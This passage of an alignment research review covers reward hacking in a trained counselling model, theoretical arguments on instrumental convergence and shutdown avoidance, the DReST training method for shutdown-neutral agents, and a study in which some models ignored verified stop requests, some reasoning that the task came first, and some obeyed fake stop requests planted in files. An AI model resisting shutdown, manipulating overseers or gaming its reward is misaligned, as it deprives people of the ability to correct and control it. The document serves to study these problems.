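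Training over several turns gave much the same result, even though the reward model was given the earlier replies and could mark down the repetition. The researchers had the counsellor write up to four replies to a simulated patient. The reward model scored each reply in light of the conversation so far, and the average of these scores reinforced all the replies. The test score rose at first and then fell while the reward continued to climb. Many of the same habits appeared, such as asking several questions at once.

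A list of penalties that grew during training did help. Every five updates, a language model read a sample of replies and looked for habits that the reward model seemed to favour, and a second model then penalised replies that showed them. This raised the final test score from 3.37 to 3.80 in single-turn training, and the score also stayed high in multi-turn training. Retraining the reward model on about 15,000 extra comparisons that targeted the known habits did not stop the decline, because the counsellor found mostly new habits.

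Baldo and colleagues show that a multi-turn reward does not by itself prevent reward hacking, but they measured counselling quality, not manipulation. Their reward also averages scores for individual replies. A judge who instead gave the finished conversation one rating might notice a pattern that no single reply's score reflects, or might remember only a comforting last message.

None of these studies directly compares how turn-level and conversation-level rewards affect manipulation, and a literature search found no other that does. A fair comparison would train the same model on the same conversations and change one thing at a time: how much of the conversation the judge reads, whether the judge rates it before or after the outcome, or which replies the rating reinforces. The booking task would suit this, since false confirmations are easy to count and the user could discover them later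 in the conversation.

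## Do goals about whole histories weaken the drive to gain power or avoid shutdown?

A robot can't deliver coffee after somebody switches it off. Staying on, keeping options open and gathering resources help with so many goals that a capable agent might pursue them almost whatever its final goal is. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. The usual examples involve goals about how things end up, such as having coffee on the desk. An agent with a goal about the whole course of events might behave differently, because it could also care about how the coffee got there.

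### Counting goals on a four-pixel screen

Alex Turner compared utility functions over states, over histories of observations, and over histories that also include the agent's actions. In his example, an agent watches a screen with four pixels, each black or white, and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips pixel 1 on the first step, it "dies", and nothing it does afterwards affects the screen. If it flips pixel 2 first, it keeps control of the screen.

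Turner takes any utility function, reshuffles its values among the outcomes in every possible way, and counts how many of the reshuffled functions favour each first move. If one outcome is available after dying and 16 are available after flipping pixel 2, then in 16 out of 17 reshuffles the agent must stay alive to reach the best of the 17.

| What the function scores | Outcomes after dying | Outcomes after flipping pixel 2 | Reshuffled functions that favour staying in control |
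|---|---|---|---|
| The final screen | 1 | 16 | 16 in 17 |
| The sequence of screens | 1 | $4^{49}$, about $3 \times 10^{29}$ | All but about 1 in $3 \times 10^{29}$ |
| The sequence of screens and actions | $4^{49}$ | $4^{49}$ | Half |

The top row represents state-based rewards. Turner assumes that the agent stays on the final screen forever and maximises its average reward, so only that screen matters. His count of 16 is too high because each step flips exactly one pixel, so only eight of the 16 screens are possible after 50 steps. This lowers the share to 8 in 9.

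Scoring the whole sequence of screens makes the tendency to stay in control much stronger, because an agent that survives can produce far more sequences than final screens. Scoring the actions as well removes the tendency, because a dead agent can still choose among $4^{49}$ action sequences, even though its actions have no effect. An arbitrary scoring function may rank one of those sequences above anything that happens on the screen.

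The definition of an observation therefore matters as much here as the definition of a state did for the coffee robot. If the screen also displayed the agent's last action, the middle row would match the bottom row.

Something like the middle row happens in computer chess. Beal and Smith studied chess programs that scored positions with random numbers, and found that those that looked further ahead still beat those that didn't. A position with many available moves leads to many random numbers, so at least one is more likely to be high, and having many moves available is also an advantage in chess.

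The bottom row offers designers little reassurance. Turner describes the typical behaviour under such functions as random twitching, which nobody would train an agent to do. Someone who wants coffee gives the same reward for thousands of different sequences of movements, as long as the coffee arrives. When a goal rewards histories with the same result equally, staying in control can become an advantage again.

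The other rows are also weak evidence about real agents. The count gives simple and complicated functions equal weight, but training may favour simple ones, and a reshuffled function can take much longer to describe than the original. In 2023 Turner added a note to the post, writing that its narrow technical claims were correct but that it was practically irrelevant to alignment, partly because real agents don't follow optimal policies.

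### From random goals to trained agents

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, include the effects of training in the count. They suppose that training determines how an agent behaves in familiar states but leaves its goal undetermined in all others. The agent then enters a new situation where one of its available actions would shut it down and from which it cannot return to any familiar state.

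Suppose the agent's goal gives shutdown a one-time value of 5 and a charging station a value of 0.3 per visit. The agent can visit the station repeatedly, and after discounting those visits count as ten, so the station is worth 3 in total and shutting down is better. If we swap the two values, the station is worth 50 in total and shutdown 0.3, so avoiding shutdown is better. Neither value made any difference in training, so both goals fit the training equally well. Every further state that the agent can keep revisiting allows another swap, so in a large enough environment most of the goals that fit the training will favour avoiding shutdown.

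*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) rejects the assumption that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. If you came across an unattended albino snake for the first time, you would probably not steal it, even though nobody taught you a rule about albino snakes. Thorstad argues that current AI systems also apply what they have learned to new cases, so a system that has learned to honour stop requests may honour them in unfamiliar situations. This is a good reason not to treat the theorem as a forecast, although an agent that has learned to finish its tasks no matter what might do that in new situations instead.

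In another paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad points out that something can be useful for a goal without being worth pursuing. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but that is no reason to expect Thorstad to rob a bank, because Thorstad also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. To predict that an agent will seize power, we would need to know that its other goals don't outweigh the gain.

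### Any behaviour has a goal to match

Some arguments for instrumental convergence start from the classical axioms of coherent preference. If an agent's choices violate these axioms, others can exploit it, so a highly intelligent agent should look like an expected utility maximiser. The worry is that such a maximiser would seek power.

In 2018 Rohin Shah pointed out that the last step doesn't follow if utility can depend on the whole history. For any fixed policy $\pi$, let

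$$U(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \pi \text{ takes action } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $\pi$ gets 1 at every step, which is the maximum. A robot that twitches forever therefore perfectly maximises some utility function, and so does a robot that always obeys.

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Steven Byrnes illustrates this with a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another, cycling through the same pizzas. The customer is wasting money if they care which pizza they end up with, but not if they enjoy making the waiter run back and forth.

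Shah's formula must be changed if the agent can affect how long the run lasts. Suppose the policy is to work at every step unless somebody asks for a stop at that step, and the only request comes at step 5 of a possible 10. An agent that obeys gets 5 points and the run ends. An agent that ignores the request and works to the end gets 4 points before step 5, none at step 5, and 5 afterward, for a total of 9. To make obedience optimal, the formula must give no points from the first departure from the policy onward. The agent that ignores the request then gets only 4.

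As an earlier section explained, functions of whole trajectories can express every goal that a state-based reward can, and many others. We can therefore infer almost nothing about whether an agent will resist shutdown from the fact alone that its goal is about histories. Shah still expects people to build agents that pursue goals in the ordinary sense, but the evidence for that has to come from how people build AI and what they want it for.

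AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, argues that coherence arguments still describe a pressure towards pursuing goals, even if they don't prove where an agent will end up. For example, an agent that cares partly about results has a reason to drop habits that interfere with achieving them.

### Wanting people to stay in control

Byrnes separates preferences about the distant future from every other kind, including preferences about how things are done. He uses this distinction to describe a corrigible AI, which lets people switch it off or change its goals and doesn't try to influence whether they do.

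His example is an AI that makes paperclips. It scores each plan by how well it fits two ideas, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control", then combines the scores. Suppose one plan leaves people in charge throughout, while another takes control from them for ten years, makes more paperclips, and then hands control back. An AI that scored only the distant future would choose the takeover, because people are in control at the end either way. In the example, the score for *remaining* in control counts against the takeover.

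Byrnes thinks such an AI would keep this preference, because a plan to rewrite itself or build a successor without it would score low on human control. The AI could still make such a change by accident. Byrnes leaves open how the AI would learn the right concept of control and what it should do in strange situations where the concept no longer makes sense.

A reader objected that preferences over histories are still preferences about consequences. Suppose an AI most prefers that nobody presses the off switch, next that somebody presses it and the AI turns off, and least that somebody presses it and the AI stays on. This AI turns off when somebody presses the switch, but it has a reason to talk people out of pressing it, much like the agent that met a stop rule by preventing requests. According to the reader, people really want a fact about cause and effect to hold, that the AI *would* turn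 off if they chose to press the switch.

Byrnes answered that a score for the whole history could also be lower if the AI manipulates people. That would remove the incentive to manipulate, but only if the scoring method detects manipulation reliably. A later critic of the proposal also insisted that the AI must shut down when asked, without manipulating anyone into or out of asking it to.

Moving from states to histories was not new either. Another reader of the post noted that earlier corrigibility papers had already defined rewards or utilities over histories, and Byrnes admitted he had not read one of them. Those papers had not solved the problem, so the difficulty must lie in choosing the right function of history.

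A good preference about how things are done might not last. In the comments on *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, a post about whether all intelligent minds become utility maximisers, Byrnes discusses the hypothesis that, as an agent gets smarter, even a weak concern for the distant future will override its concern for acting well. He has seen no good argument for this, and an agent that cares about acting well would not plan to stop caring about it.

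He is more worried about competition. Other things being equal, an AI that cares only about future paperclips will make more of them than one that also cares about human control. Byrnes has compared this with a stock-market game in which some pupils ignore their profits and try to push prices to funny numbers. Someone replied that those pupils would soon run out of money, leaving the market to players who want profits. But the post questions whether single-minded agents would take over. For example, an AI that only wants to understand one branch of mathematics might do best by creating researchers who enjoy mathematics in general.

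Developers also select for agents that steer towards results when they train them on long tasks and reward the result. Unless something else in training favours leaving people in control, there is little reason to expect a preference like the one Byrnes describes.

### Paying less for a repeated length

Human control is hard to define and measure, but the length of a run is easy to measure. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) uses run length to train agents that are indifferent to when they get shut down. Its reward, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), depends on earlier runs as well as the current one, and is lower when the agent repeats the same length.

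The agent collects coins in a gridworld where a run ends after a fixed number of steps unless the agent presses a button that delays shutdown. It plays the same gridworld many times in a row. In run $i$ of the series, a coin of value $c$ earns

$$\lambda^{\,N_i(l) - \frac{i-1}{k}} \cdot \frac{c}{m}.$$

Here $l$ is the length of the current run, $N_i(l)$ is the number of earlier runs in the series with that length, and $k$ is the number of lengths the agent can choose from. The constant $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, and $m$ is the most the agent could collect in a run of length $l$.

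Suppose there are two lengths, three runs and $\lambda = 0.8$, and the agent always collects everything it can.

| Lengths chosen | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, short, short | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 2.69 |
| Short, short, long | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.25 | 3.14 |
| Short, long, then either | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 3.12 |

Swapping "short" and "long" everywhere gives the same totals. An agent that could count its runs would learn to choose short, short, long (or long, long, short) every time. To prevent this, Thornley and colleagues make sure that the agent can't tell the runs apart. It then has to use the same probability $p$ of choosing "long" in every run, and its expected total is about

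$$2.69 + 1.30\,p(1-p).$$

This is highest at $p = 0.5$, where it is 3.02. Always choosing the same length earns 2.69. DReST works only if the agent lacks access to the memory that its reward uses, whereas the coffee robot needed that access.

Dividing by $m$ means that an agent that collects every available coin earns no more reward from a long run than from a short one, even if the long run has more coins. Leaving coins behind lowers the reward at any length. Thornley and colleagues prove that, in any series of more than one run, an optimal policy chooses every available length with equal probability and collects as many coins as possible at each.

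### Why random choices need not mean random resistance

Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent that chooses at random whether to press the delay button in training would not choose at random whether to resist shutdown in the real world. They take the random choice in training to show a lack of preference, because in their terms an agent prefers one option to another only if it reliably chooses it. An agent trained with DReST should have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. Such an agent violates the completeness axiom, so it is not an expected utility maximiser.

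In the real world, an agent usually chooses between actions that each make some lengths more likely than others. Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent with these preferences never gives anything up to make one length more likely than another, provided it meets some further conditions that a capable agent would probably meet. They call such an agent neutral.

For example, suppose an agent has a 50% chance of being shut down early. It can accept that chance or spend one coin to reduce it to 10%.

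| Choice | Coins if the run is short | Coins if the run is long | Expected coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | 4 | 10 | 7.0 |
| Pay to make shutdown less likely | 3 | 9 | 8.4 |

An ordinary maximiser pays. A neutral agent leaves shutdown alone, because it then gets more coins whether the run turns out short or long.

Neutrality only stops an agent from making sacrifices to influence when it is shut down, so it gives no guarantee if the agent can avoid shutdown without giving anything up. It also doesn't limit other kinds of power. A neutral agent still has the usual reasons to acquire money or a network of helpers if they would be useful however long the run lasts. One of the researchers acknowledged that such an agent might create other agents, but argued that exact copies would be neutral too and that a neutral agent would not make sacrifices to hide what it was doing.

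### What DReST did to larger models

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tried the method on neural networks in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They trained gridworld agents with the standard algorithms PPO and A2C, and fine-tuned the language models Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each language model chose between four written options: a good short run, a bad short run, a good long run or a bad long run.

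The researchers then tested all the agents on new gridworlds or new kinds of task. Usefulness is the average share of the available coins or points that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality measures how random the choice of length is, from 0 if the agent always chooses the same length to 1 if it chooses two lengths equally often.

| Agent | Usefulness, without DReST | Usefulness, with DReST | Neutrality, without DReST | Neutrality, with DReST |
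|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| A2C | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Qwen | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Llama | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

For the gridworld agents, "without DReST" means training with an ordinary reward for coins. These agents did better than the DReST agents on the training gridworlds but worse on new ones. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from memorising particular layouts. For the language models, "without DReST" means before fine-tuning, so the table can't show whether an ordinary reward would have improved them as much.

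A harder experiment tested whether random choice in training leads to neutrality in situations like the one with the coins above. In 500 new prompts, the language models could pay to make an early shutdown less likely. Paying raised the expected score but lowered the score at each length. After training, Qwen's average probability of paying fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. Paying was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts for each model before training, and almost never afterward.

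These changes are large for models that had no training on such choices. But a neutral agent would never give up score to influence shutdown, and a model that acts on these probabilities would still do so about a quarter of the time. Llama also seems to have learned a cruder lesson, since it became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so left its score unchanged or raised it at every length. Qwen was close to indifferent when influence didn't affect its score, as the theory predicts.

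An earlier version of the study used a smaller Llama model and let it influence a human overseer. DReST agents influenced the overseer on 47% of prompts, compared with 91% for agents trained with an ordinary reward. In both versions the models only picked from a list, so the results may not reliably predict what an agent would do with real tools.

### Is neutrality worth the price?

Thorstad mainly objects that DReST makes agents worse at their tasks. In one of Cullen and colleagues' gridworlds, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run, or a coin worth 4 if it first presses a button that delays shutdown. An agent that always presses the button collects 4. A DReST agent presses it half the time and averages 3, yet both have a usefulness of 1, because the measure compares each run only with others of the same length. If the larger coin were worth 100, the averages would be 100 and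 51.

As Thorstad says, the gap can grow without limit, but with two lengths the DReST agent always gets at least half of the maximum. Thorstad compares the agent's reasoning to that of a tax dodger who argues that they will be better off not having paid, whether or not they go to jail. This argument ignores that paying affects the chance of jail.

Cullen and colleagues had already said that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. Their answer relies on Thornley's argument that a neutral agent in the real world would not choose at random how long to work. It would treat the chance of each length as fixed and do as well as it could. They have not yet tested this argument. Even if it is right, the neutral agent in the coin example gives up 1.4 expected coins. Any method that stops an agent from resisting shutdown involves that loss, which is harder to justify when the people in charge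 would have been happy for the agent to keep running.

Thorstad also doubts that the problem is serious enough to justify the drawbacks of solving it, at least where existential catastrophe is concerned. In 2024 Thornley proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that expects to do better by staying on will prevent people from pressing its shutdown button. One condition is that the agent does not care whether its history includes interfering with the button. Thorstad replies that an agent can care about this. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but once told to drop it, the dog prefers to obey. An AI that respects people's wishes could have a similar history-dependent preference. It could also take an urgent request to stop as evidence that carrying on would be dangerous.

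Thornley argued that it would be hard to train an agent to be averse to interfering with the shutdown button. Thorstad thinks designers would need to train this aversion only if the agent were otherwise willing to ignore people's wishes, and the theorem does not show that it would be.

In *ShutdownMod*, a newer study that Thornley co-wrote, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of agents working on programming and command-line tasks. They gave seven recent models a way to check that each request came from a trusted operator. Over 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of tasks, 1.4% on another and 3.6% on the third, Terminal-Bench 2. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2.

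Thorstad could point out that the models nearly always stopped and that the tasks were ordinary. But a clear request was not always enough to stop them. In recordings of real developers' sessions, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. About a quarter of the non-compliant responses in those sessions said that the task came first, although a model's stated reason may not be what caused its behaviour.

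Biyani and colleagues also ran tests in which the agents had no way to check the sender. Non-compliance on Terminal-Bench 2 rose to 47.5% for Qwen and from zero to 23% for another model, Fable 5. When the researchers hid fake stop requests in files the agents were reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 and Qwen obeyed none. An agent that stops for anyone is easy to sabotage, so a goal of complying with requests has to account for who made them.

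Biyani and colleagues did not test models trained with DReST. Cullen and colleagues list Terminal-Bench among the environments where they hope to try DReST next.
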